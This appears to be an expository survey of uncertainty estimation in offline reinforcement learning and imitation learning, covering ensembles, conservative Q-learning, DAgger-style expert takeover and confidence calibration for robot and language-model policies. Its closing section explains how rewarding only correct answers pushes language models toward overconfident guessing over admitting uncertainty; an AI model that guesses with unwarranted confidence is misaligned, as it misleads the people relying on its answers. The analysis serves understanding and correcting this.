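### Why caution needs better estimates than exploration

Uncertainty estimates had already worked well for exploration, but their record on fixed data was weak. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the different demands of the two tasks. An exploring agent only needs its set of plausible behaviours to include some good ones, even if many others are bad. An agent learning cautiously from fixed data needs the estimate to show how far it can trust each value, which they call "a much higher bar".

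Suppose there are 1,000 bad actions outside the data and an estimate correctly assigns high uncertainty to 990 of them. An exploring agent loses little by overlooking the other ten. When a policy learns from fixed data, those ten carry no uncertainty penalty, and training will tend to find the one with the most inflated value. An estimate can therefore be right about 99% of the bad actions and still fail to protect the policy. Overestimating uncertainty also does more harm with fixed data. If the estimate is too high for a good grasp, a cautious robot arm never uses it, whereas an exploring arm tries the grasp and the uncertainty falls.

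In 2020, Levine and colleagues found that methods that constrained the policy or lowered its value estimates seemed to outperform methods based purely on uncertainty. They added that better uncertainty estimates might change this.

### Penalising a model's predictions

Like PETS, MOPO and MOReL (both from 2020) use an ensemble to predict the results of actions, but they train a policy on the simulated experience. To stop the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes, they replace the predicted reward r̂ with

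r̂ − λu

where u is an uncertainty estimate and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If r̂ is 1 and u is 0.3, λ = 1 leaves a reward of 0.7 and λ = 5 turns it into −0.5.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six choices of u, including those used by MOReL and MOPO. MOReL uses the largest difference between any two ensemble members' predictions. MOPO uses the largest variance that any member predicts, which is closer to a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, although it often rises in unfamiliar places too.

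To test how well each penalty tracked the model's actual error, Lu and colleagues trained policies without any penalty, picked those whose simulated returns were most inflated, and replayed their simulated steps in the true environment. On a hopping robot, the four better penalties had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.79 with that error. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, they were less accurate on the states these exploiting policies visited, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.61, than on recorded data from other policies, where the correlations were 0.78 to 0.82. The other two penalties had correlations of only −0.02 to 0.50.

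Large errors were also hard to isolate. The better penalties ranked a step with an error in the largest 1% above an ordinary step about 92% to 93% of the time. But because such large errors are rare, at most about 27% of the steps flagged, averaged across thresholds, had one.

Even a penalty that ranks errors correctly needs the right strength. Lu and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose the penalty, its weight λ, the number of models and the length of the simulations separately for each of 12 datasets. The average score rose from 34 for their version of MOPO to 65, and the chosen values of λ ranged from 0.2 to 39. When they used a single setting for all 12 datasets, with a weight that adjusted automatically during training, the average was 49.

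### Taking the lowest of many critics

SAC-N, which An and colleagues introduced, needs no model of the environment. Its target uses the lowest estimate from N critics, where soft actor-critic has two:

r + γ × the minimum of Q₁(s′,a′), …, Q_N(s′,a′)

The full target also includes soft actor-critic's entropy term. An and colleagues confirmed that the critics disagreed more about random actions than about recorded ones, so random actions received a much larger penalty.

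If the errors of the N critics are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum of their estimates lies below the mean by a multiple of σ that depends only on N. The table shows the result for a familiar grasp with a mean estimate of 0.6 and σ = 0.02, and for an unfamiliar grasp with a mean of 0.8 and σ = 0.2.

| Critics | Expected minimum | Familiar grasp | Unfamiliar grasp |
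|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | mean − 0.56σ | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 10 | mean − 1.54σ | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 500 | mean − 3.04σ | 0.54 | 0.19 |

With two critics, the arm chooses the unfamiliar grasp, and with ten it chooses the familiar one, even though the critics' mean estimate and disagreement for each grasp stay the same. With 500 critics, the unfamiliar grasp would need a mean estimate of about 1.15 to be chosen, which is impossible if a perfect attempt is worth 1. The number of critics, N, therefore controls how pessimistic the arm is as much as it helps measure what the arm doesn't know.

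SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on some hopping datasets, but no more than five on datasets that recorded a policy's whole learning history and so covered many different actions. An and colleagues traced the large numbers to critics whose estimates changed in the same way around each recorded action. For example, two critics might give the same estimate for a grip 2 cm from the edge of a mug. If both estimates rise by 0.1 per centimetre, they are still equal at 3 cm, so taking the minimum adds no caution there. If one rises and the other falls at that rate, they differ by 0.2. A second algorithm, EDAC, rewards such differences in slope during training, and it needed fewer than 50 critics.

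On the 18 locomotion datasets, SAC-N averaged 84.5 and EDAC 85.2, against 73.7 for conservative Q-learning, the previous leader. Training 500 critics took only about twice as long as training two and used 5.1 GB of memory instead of 1.3 GB, because the critics were small networks whose inputs were measurements such as joint angles. Results were less consistent on a simulated hand. With only 5,000 recorded steps of people turning a pen, SAC-N scored 9.5, below behaviour cloning's 25.8, though EDAC reached 52.

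Later researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources the ensemble needs or make its pessimism more precise. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026) let all the critics share one weight matrix per layer and give each critic two vectors of its own. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, each extra critic adds 512 numbers instead of 65,536. The number of critics still controls the degree of pessimism.

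Chenreddy and Delage object that SAC-N often mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty and takes the worst case for each action separately. Suppose one critic assigns 0.8 to grasping the handle and 0.4 to grasping the rim, and another assigns the reverse. A policy that uses each grasp half the time is worth 0.6 according to both critics, but SAC-N assigns it 0.4 because it takes the lowest estimate for each grasp before averaging. Their method takes the worst case over a set of plausible combinations of action values, so the choice of set controls how pessimistic the policy is.

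### Caution without an uncertainty estimate

Conservative Q-learning lowers values directly. It adds a term to the critic's training loss:

α × (average Q over actions the critic rates highly − average Q over recorded actions)

Levine and colleagues explain that ordinary training keeps the values of recorded actions steady, so the extra term mainly lowers high values for other actions. With a suitable α, the critic's average value for the current policy is a lower bound on the policy's true average value.

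Suppose the critic gives a recorded grasp a value of 0.6 and an unrecorded one 0.9. In a common version of the method, which weights actions by exp(Q), the unrecorded grasp gets 57% of the weight. The term then pushes its value down and the recorded grasp's value up, each with a strength of 0.57α. That strength depends on the two values, not on how much evidence supports them. Nguyen and colleagues criticise the method for penalising all unfamiliar actions alike, and Levine and colleagues warn that it can undervalue good actions that appear rarely in a small dataset.

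Implicit Q-learning never evaluates the critic on unrecorded actions during training. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. The first learns the value of a state by expectile regression, a form of averaging that gives more weight to targets above the current estimate. If recorded actions in a state have values of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, their ordinary average is 0.5. If targets above the estimate get nine times the weight of those below it, the result is 0.74, close to the value of the best recorded action. The second part imitates the dataset, giving more weight to actions with values above this estimate.

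A third approach adds an imitation term to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the policy π maximises

Q(s,π(s)) − β(π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. Suppose the recorded grip is 2 cm from the mug's edge and the critic's estimate rises by 0.1 for every further centimetre. With β = 0.05 the policy moves 1 cm from the recorded grip, and with β = 0.5 it moves 0.1 cm. ReBRAC, a refined version from 2023, is one of the strongest methods of this type.

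Staying close to the data is a poor rule when the recorded behavior is bad. Levine and colleagues consider a dataset of random actions. It covers every action well enough for plain reinforcement learning to succeed, but a policy that has to match the recorded action probabilities will remain largely random.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

Methods that learn from fixed data still have settings such as N, λ, α or β, and engineers usually choose them by running the trained policies in the real environment. This partly defeats the purpose of learning without such trials, and it favours whichever method received more tuning.

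*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReBRAC and tuned it by the same procedure as two rivals. ReBRAC had the best average on maze and hand tasks, but SAC-RND, which penalises unfamiliar actions using random network distillation, was slightly better at locomotion. In *CORL* (2022), a library of standard implementations, EDAC led clearly on locomotion and SAC-N on simple mazes, but neither could solve the mazes with a four-legged robot, and both did poorly on the hand tasks. ReBRAC, implicit Q-learning and another method based on weighted imitation were strongest on average. Conservative Q-learning was extremely sensitive to its settings.

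Jackson and colleagues included the tuning budget in their comparison of ten methods. For each method, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range. They then repeatedly simulated an engineer who had eight of these policies and had to pick the best by running one episode at a time. Across nine datasets, ReBRAC ranked first at one or more budgets on five, and implicit Q-learning did so on four. MOPO, MOReL and COMBO (a related method that lowers values instead of measuring uncertainty) did not beat behaviour cloning at any budget on any dataset outside locomotion.

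The uncertainty penalty may not be the main reason for those failures. Developers had originally tuned all three methods on locomotion alone, and COMBO, which has no such penalty, also did badly. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's model but trained the policy with ReBRAC's method, the combination beat the earlier model-based methods on six of the nine datasets. Still, the comparisons show that an imitation term or weighted imitation works across a wider range of tasks than the ensemble methods tested, which is why a developer with little opportunity to tune would start with one of those.

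### A Bayesian agent without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that the field adopted caution too broadly. A cautious method maximises the return under the worst plausible model of the world. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, instead maximises the average return over an approximate posterior of world models. Its policy has a memory, so it can infer during use which model fits its environment, much as the coin-predicting network inferred which coin it had.

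Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains no plays of the second. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the second and then settles on whichever seems better. Suppose it plays 100 rounds, spends ten of them on the unknown machine and then chooses correctly. If the unknown machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent wins 90 times on average, against 50 for the cautious agent. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent wins 46 times. The gamble is attractive because a failed trial does so little harm, whereas a failed trial with a wine glass could break it. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

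Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to prevent inflated values, and it mainly uses long simulations. After H simulated steps, the target is the sum of the predicted rewards plus γᴴ times the critic's estimate. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 256, so its errors matter much less. Errors in the model can now build up, and several design choices limit them:

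- An ensemble of 100 models approximates the posterior, and each simulation uses one model throughout.
- A simulation ends when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore limits how long a simulation runs and doesn't reduce the reward.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In one test without it, predictions diverged after about ten steps.
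- Training mixes real and simulated data, and the memory learns much more slowly than the rest of the policy. Ni and colleagues tuned both settings for each dataset.

They tested NEUBAY on D4RL and on NeoRL, which uses similar robots but has narrower data. The first two rows of the table show NEUBAY against the best competing methods in their comparison, and the last two show it against the best model-based ones. All of these competing methods are cautious.

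| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL hand tasks | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL four-legged robot in mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY had the best average score so far on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets and five of seven with medium quality and moderately broad coverage, but only three of 15 with narrow coverage.

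Ni and colleagues also changed one part of NEUBAY at a time. Ending simulations at the 90th percentile of the dataset's uncertainty, instead of the maximum, cut the D4RL locomotion score from 80 to 23, because the critic's values became badly inflated. Using five models instead of 100 cut it to 66. Removing the memory lowered it only to 76, and on NeoRL the policy without memory did slightly better (67 against 65). Adapting during use therefore seems to explain less of the locomotion results than the slot-machine example suggests. The memory was essential in the mazes, however, where removing it cut the average from 43 to 1 on the four mazes where NEUBAY ever succeeded.

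Putting the penalty back had mixed effects. A small penalty left the D4RL locomotion average unchanged, and a large one lowered it to 57. On medium-quality hopping data, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, but in the mazes even the smallest penalty tested cut the average from 43 to 5. The right amount of caution varied by dataset. Ni and colleagues, like most of their rivals, chose NEUBAY's settings by testing policies in the true environment.

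NEUBAY also needs far more computation than the simpler methods. On one HalfCheetah dataset, a run took about ten hours, including six to train models that later runs can reuse. Jackson and colleagues trained ReBRAC on the same dataset and the same type of GPU in seven minutes and implicit Q-learning in four, using half as many training updates as the NEUBAY run.

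## Why do imitation policies misjudge their own competence?

Imitation keeps a policy close to what people did, so it became a popular way to be cautious when learning from fixed data. But it gives the policy no information about its chance of success. Whether the policy's probability for an action predicts success depends on how much the demonstrators varied, what they knew and how long the task is.

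### Demonstrators who do different things

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug past a vase, and half of the demonstrators went safely around it on the left and half on the right. A policy that gives each route a 50% probability may look uncertain even if it has fully learned both.

An ensemble can be overconfident or underconfident when a task has more than one correct solution. Suppose some demonstrations move a robot arm 10 cm to the left of a vase and others move it 10 cm to the right. Networks trained to minimise squared error predict the average of the recorded actions, which leads straight into the vase. In an ensemble of five such networks, all five learn this average, so they agree with one another while the arm knocks the vase over. If each network instead outputs one complete route, two may go left and three right, and their disagreement is large even though all five are correct.

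Many imitation methods avoid the problem by assuming that it doesn't arise. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), for example, assumes that the expert is mainly unimodal, meaning that it has one typical action in each situation.

### Demonstrators who know more than the policy

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, describes a different problem, which arises when demonstrators act on facts that the policy cannot observe. Suppose people carry closed boxes that hold either wine glasses or books. They packed the boxes themselves, so they carry the glasses slowly and the books quickly, but the camera sees only the lid. If z stands for the contents, the best prediction of the demonstrator's action is

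p(a|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(a|x,z)

With equal numbers of each box, the policy assigns a 50% probability to each speed. When it samples an action, it is in effect guessing the contents and then acting as confidently as someone who had packed the box. It therefore moves half of the boxes of glasses at the speed meant for books. The demonstrators never opened a box to check, so the policy doesn't learn to check either. This problem doesn't show up in the training loss, because the policy's predictions are as good as its inputs allow.

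Conversely, if the policy can read a label that the demonstrators could not, it will still open every box, because they did. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and makes the policy look less capable than it is. Differences in skill have the same effect as differences in information. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will use a calculator as rarely as they did. Gao expects the problem to persist in very capable models, because the training objective does not reward calibration at any scale.

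An imitation policy that remembers its own actions can become certain that a guess was right. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that leave out what the expert knew, so when it has to act, it picks each box half the time. But the chosen box always held the prize in the recordings, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts the prize with certainty, when the true probability is 50%.

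The same calculation applies to the arm. Suppose demonstrators move quickly in 95% of steps when carrying books and 5% when carrying glasses. The arm's first step is effectively a coin toss between quick and slow. If it happens to be quick, Bayes' rule applied to the recorded history gives a 95% probability of books, and 99.7% after a second quick step, even though all of this apparent evidence comes from the arm's own random choice.

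Ortega and colleagues correct the error by treating the model's own actions as interventions. If o is what the arm observes after action a, the two ways of updating are

as a recording: P(z|a,o) ∝ P(z) P(a|z) P(o|z,a)

as an intervention: P(z|do(a),o) ∝ P(z) P(o|z,a)

The second leaves out P(a|z), so the probability of books stays at 50% until the arm observes something informative, such as the weight of the box. A policy that updates this way converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions. The correction requires knowing which variables cause which, and it makes no difference when the observation already reveals the hidden fact, as with a transparent box.

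### Small errors in long tasks

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each action is a poor guide to success on a long task, because small risks compound. If each of 100 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, all of them succeed only about 37% of the time. Averaging confidence over the steps doesn't help. An attempt with 99% confidence at every step has the same average as one with 100% at 99 steps and 0% at the other, but the second is certain to fail.

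Real errors are rarely independent, because one slip makes another more likely. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) summarises the theory, which Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010. If a policy errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrators' states, its total loss over T steps can exceed theirs by an amount proportional to εT². Suppose ε is 0.001, T is 100 and the policy never recovers from a slip. A slip at step t then ruins about 100 − t steps, so the policy loses about five steps on average. If it recovered immediately, it would lose 0.1 steps on average.

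### Asking an expert

DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by collecting data where the policy actually goes. The policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the policy trains on the answers. Letting a half-trained policy act can be dangerous, however, so EnsembleDAgger decides at each step whether the policy or the expert should be in control:

1. The members of an ensemble each propose an action. If the variance of their proposals exceeds a threshold, the expert acts. Menda and colleagues call this the doubt rule.
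2. Otherwise, the program compares the average proposal with the expert's action. The policy acts only if the two are close enough, which is the discrepancy rule.

In a simulated pendulum task using an ensemble of ten networks, the discrepancy rule alone let the policy act in scattered, often dangerous states where it agreed with the expert by chance. The doubt rule kept it near states that the expert had labelled. On HalfCheetah, the doubt rule trained a better policy than the discrepancy rule for the same loss of performance while the policy and the expert shared control. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. This assumption fails at bottlenecks, where even the expert has to operate close to danger.

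*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a critic that estimates the chance of finishing the task. It uses the critic only in familiar states, because the critic's estimates are unreliable elsewhere. It sets both of its thresholds from a budget for human help. If a person should take over at about 1% of steps, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the values seen so far.

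In the test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg, and the method started from 30 demonstrations.

| Training method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – |
| Person decides when to intervene | 57 | 20 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without ensemble disagreement | 49 | 12 | 35 |
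| ThriftyDAgger without the critic | 49 | 18 | 8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 44 |

Both signals were useful. However, ThriftyDAgger also collected about twice as many human actions per episode as the human-gated version, in which a person decided when to intervene, and this may explain part of its lead. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human help. ThriftyDAgger then succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts, the human-gated version in 10 and behaviour cloning in none.

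Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 when people had to watch all three and decide for themselves when to step in.

Newer methods for large policies often don't use an ensemble. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors the signals that pass from a policy's vision-language model to the part that generates actions. It finds the main directions in which these signals vary during demonstrations, and the robot requests help when the current signal has too large a component outside those directions.

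The timing of the robot's request for help also matters. With the same number of expert actions for training, one simulated policy reached 42% success if the expert took over immediately and 78% if the expert took over at step 80. An early takeover uses up expert actions on movements the policy already performs well, while a late one can miss part of what the policy needs to learn. TimelyDAgger therefore adjusts its threshold after each intervention. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the robot requests help earlier next time. If the policy would have done much the same as the expert, the robot requests help later.

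This gave the highest success rate after training in 13 of 15 task-policy combinations. A program played the expert in these simulations, so the results don't include human delays or mistakes.

### Penalising disagreement during training

A policy can also learn from disagreement to stay in familiar states, without further help from an expert. Brantley and colleagues train an ensemble on the demonstrations, then train a separate policy with both imitation and reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning, the penalty for an action is +1 if the ensemble's disagreement is higher than nearly all the values measured on the demonstrations, and −1 otherwise.

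Under idealised assumptions, the extra loss is proportional to εκT instead of εT². κ is small if the demonstrations cover the familiar states well and the ensemble disagrees everywhere else. In a three-state example where behaviour cloning's extra loss grows as fast as possible, κ is at most about 12 for any task length. But κ grows without limit as disagreement outside the data approaches zero, so the guarantee is of little use if the ensemble's members agree on unfamiliar inputs, as those of large networks may do.

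With 1 to 20 demonstrations, the method beat behaviour cloning in most settings across six Atari games, often by a wide margin. On six simulated control tasks, the two usually performed about equally well, and behaviour cloning sometimes matched the expert after only three demonstrations. Compounding errors are therefore much worse in some tasks than in others.

Brantley and colleagues also explain why the penalty on ensemble disagreement cannot replace imitation. Suppose a demonstrator makes a particular mistake 10% of the time. With enough examples of both the mistake and the right action, the ensemble agrees on how often each occurs, so the penalty applies to neither. A policy trained on the penalty alone could then make the mistake every time.

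### A Bayesian imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked out what a policy could guarantee if it maintained a true posterior over possible demonstrators. Each model in their theory gives a probability for every action the demonstrator might take. After each action that the demonstrator chooses, Bayes' rule updates the models' weights. The imitator then does the following:

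1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.01, a model with 0.1% of the total weight drops out if the models above it hold nearly all the rest.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

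Two models and two routes are enough to show the effect.

| Model A (left/right) | Model B (left/right) | Goes left | Goes right | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 70/30 | 60/40 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the models all predict that demonstrators use both routes, so the imitator doesn't issue a query. In the last row, each model's prediction is certain but the predictions conflict, so the imitator always issues one. The rule therefore handles varied demonstrations correctly.

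If the true demonstrator is among the remaining models, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The imitator asks the demonstrator for help less and less often, and any event that is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts stays unlikely when the imitator does. These results hold even if the world never resets, so they apply when the imitator could not try again after a disaster.

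The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the true demonstrator is one of the models and that α is well below that model's prior weight, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues concede that the first assumption is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice for choosing α. The strongest results also assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The bound on questions is very loose too. For a set of possible actions 𝒜, the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most

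|𝒜| × (24/w + 12) / α³

With four actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the true model stays in the set with at least 99% probability, but the imitator could ask at every step for about 10²⁰ steps without exceeding the bound.

An imitator in a toy experiment did far better. It had about half a million models and chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which involved a request, it asked the demonstrator 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

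That model class had a simple structure of 12 separate features, each with three possible values. In the most general version, the class contains every computer program that runs in linear time. There are about 2ⁿ programs with n bits, and each has to predict the demonstrator's next action from the whole history. A prior that favours short programs gives a 100-bit program a weight of around 10⁻³⁰. Since α must be smaller still, the bound would exceed 10¹²⁰. A neural network policy takes billions of bits to describe, far more than 100.

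An engineer could apply the same rule to an ensemble of five networks, but nothing ensures that one of them matches the demonstrator, so the guarantee would no longer hold. The theory also assumes that the demonstrator chooses actions based on the same history that the imitator sees. In the closed-box example, every model may correctly predict a 50/50 split between slow and quick, and then the imitator guesses without asking.

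### Disagreement between flow-matching policies

Most of the latest generalist robot policies generate actions by flow matching, which avoids averaging the two routes around the vase. Training mixes a recorded action x₁ with random noise x₀ to give

xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). The network sees xₛ, s and the robot's observation, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. In use, the policy starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a short distance in the predicted direction. Noise that starts slightly to the left tends to end as the left route and noise to the right as the right route, so the finished action is rarely the average.

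This process produces an action without calculating its probability, and recovering that probability afterwards takes a great deal of computation. Comparing the actions from two models doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, since both models may have learned both routes and happen to produce different ones. Römer and colleagues instead compare the velocities that two models predict at the same point.

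Let u₁ and u₂ be the models' velocity fields, and p₁ and p₂ the distributions of their partly finished actions at time s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the distributions is the average of log(p₁/p₂) under p₁. A formula for its final value follows in three steps:

1. Both models start from the same noise, so D is zero at s = 0. After that, it changes at a rate equal to the average of (u₁ − u₂)·(∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂), where ∇log p points in the direction in which log p rises fastest.
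2. For this way of mixing noise and actions, ∇log p = (s u − x)/(1 − s). Subtracting the two models' versions at the same x gives (u₁ − u₂) × s/(1 − s).
3. Substituting this into the first step and adding up the changes from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

D = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × average of ‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

If one model predicts a grip 2 cm from an object's edge and the other predicts 6 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the divergence between them is 8. If both models have learned the same two routes around a vase, their velocities match everywhere and the divergence is zero.

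The average divergence between pairs of models is approximately an upper limit on the epistemic part of the entropy formula. Römer and colleagues estimate this divergence from the ten small steps that generate an action, and call the result velocity-field disagreement. Differences between the models' velocities get more weight later in the process, with a weight of 1 halfway through (s = 0.5) and 9 at s = 0.9.

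The ensemble has only two members, both fine-tuned from one pretrained policy on the same data in a different order, because training several large policies from scratch would take too much compute. On ten long simulated tasks, the rank correlation between low disagreement and success was 0.44 to 0.71 for three policies with up to 6 billion parameters. When disagreement was measured by comparing the two models' finished actions, the correlation was only −0.12 to 0.50, as one would expect if the models sometimes disagreed only because they chose different good routes.

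Römer and colleagues set the threshold for a failure alarm using 10 or 20 successful attempts per task. Averaged over two simulated benchmarks and a real robot, the alarm had a balanced accuracy of 72%. The best competing method, a detector trained on the policy's observations, scored 8 points lower. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The alarm stayed off in 81% of successful attempts, which implies that it caught only about 63% of failures if both figures cover the same attempts.

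The table shows the trade-off between accuracy and computation on the real robot.

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Time per decision, relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four models | 78% | 2.48 times |
| Two models | 73% | 1.53 times |
| Two models, fewest calculations | 70% | 1.19 times |
| One model and a copy with random changes to its weights | 68% | 1.17 times |

Velocity-field disagreement also helped choose which demonstrations to collect. The program picked tasks with high average disagreement more often, then chose the starting position with the highest disagreement for the demonstration. After 150 demonstrations, average success on three real tasks, with partial credit for completed stages, was 47%, compared with 39% for the best competing selection method.

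Römer and colleagues warn that some scenes may look simple but be hard for the policy, for example because objects interact in complicated ways when they touch. Two models that start from the same pretrained policy may also share its mistakes, in which case their disagreement is low.

### Changing one model instead of training several

Randomly changing a policy's weights makes it possible to estimate uncertainty without training a second model. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) compares the original policy with four copies that have small random changes to selected layers. All five start from the same noise, so differences between their actions come only from the weights. The variance of those actions is the uncertainty estimate, and the robot always follows the original policy.

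If the training data strongly determine the right action, small changes to the weights should have little effect on the action the model chooses. Lee and Har contrast changing the weights with running one unchanged model several times with different noise, which mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. Over 6,000 simulated attempts with moved objects, altered scenes or changed appearances, their method had the best average detection score of the five they compared.

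The advantage depended on the task. When objects moved in one set of tasks, a failed attempt had higher uncertainty than a successful one 96% of the time, compared with 94% for varying the noise. In another set, the figures were 64% and 48%, where chance would give 50%. The random changes only produce networks close to the trained one, so they can miss a very different policy that would fit the demonstrations equally well.

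### Calibration over a whole task

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) directly compare four policies' confidence with whether they complete their tasks. These policies output actions as discrete tokens, such as one token for each direction of movement. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens, usually before the robot's first movement, and treat the result as a forecast of success. They test this forecast against the outcomes of simulated attempts because nothing in training makes it accurate.

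The first of two proposed corrections is to reword the instruction several times, for instance from "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug", and average the robot's confidence across the wordings. The robot still follows the original instruction. Averaging consistently reduced calibration error across models and tasks.

The second correction rescales each part of the action separately, because a policy can be overconfident about one and underconfident about another. Demonstrations contain far more examples of opening and closing the gripper than of rotating the wrist, for example. If c is the probability of the chosen token for one part, its corrected value is

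1 / (1 + exp(−(αc + β)))

where α and β come from a small set of attempts with known outcomes. Zollo and Zemel caution that their findings come from fine-tuned, token-based policies in simulation. Flow-matching policies have no token probabilities to average, though both corrections could apply to another confidence score.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, update the forecast as the task proceeds. They extend the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and an outcome of 1 for success or 0 for failure, to a whole sequence of forecasts. If the true chance of success from some state is p, a forecast c has an expected penalty of

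p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The expected penalty is smallest when the forecast c equals the probability of success p. With p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9. The best forecast at every step is therefore the probability of eventual success, which is the policy's value function if success earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting.

Temporal-difference learning can therefore calibrate confidence. Each forecast moves towards the next one, and the last moves towards the outcome. The method outperformed the previous best on simulated and real-robot data. It also made single-action probabilities competitive uncertainty estimates, although earlier work with other calibration methods had found them weak. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues thus suggest that these probabilities contain useful information about success, even though their raw values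 predict it poorly.

A forecast of success trained on recorded outcomes can also expose errors that disagreement between ensemble members misses. Suppose half of the boxes hold glasses, and the arm breaks the glasses whenever it carries them quickly but otherwise succeeds. If it carries half of the boxes of glasses quickly, it fails on a quarter of all boxes, so the forecast should settle at 75%. An ensemble whose members all predict the same 50/50 split between fast and slow shows no epistemic uncertainty. But the forecast depends on recorded successes and failures, and 75% would no longer be right if the arm began to receive mostly glasses.

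## What does reinforcement learning do to uncertainty in language models?

Language models are the most widely used policies trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) of existing text, which is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant, usually through more imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, or from a reward model trained on people's judgements. Researchers can often test the same model before and after post-training, so the effect on its confidence is unusually easy to see.

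### Why a reward for correct answers encourages guessing

The pretraining loss, −log p, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability. Suppose a model's best answer to a certain kind of question is right 30% of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability of q and we count all other answers together, its average loss is

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

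This comes to 0.61 for q = 0.3 and 1.64 for q = 0.9, so overconfidence is costly.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The model gives its best answer a probability of 30% and seven others 10% each, and these probabilities are accurate. It earns 0.3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.16 on average if it picks answers at random with these probabilities, and 0.30 if it always gives the best one. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the best answer's probability towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 30% of the time. "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least as good.

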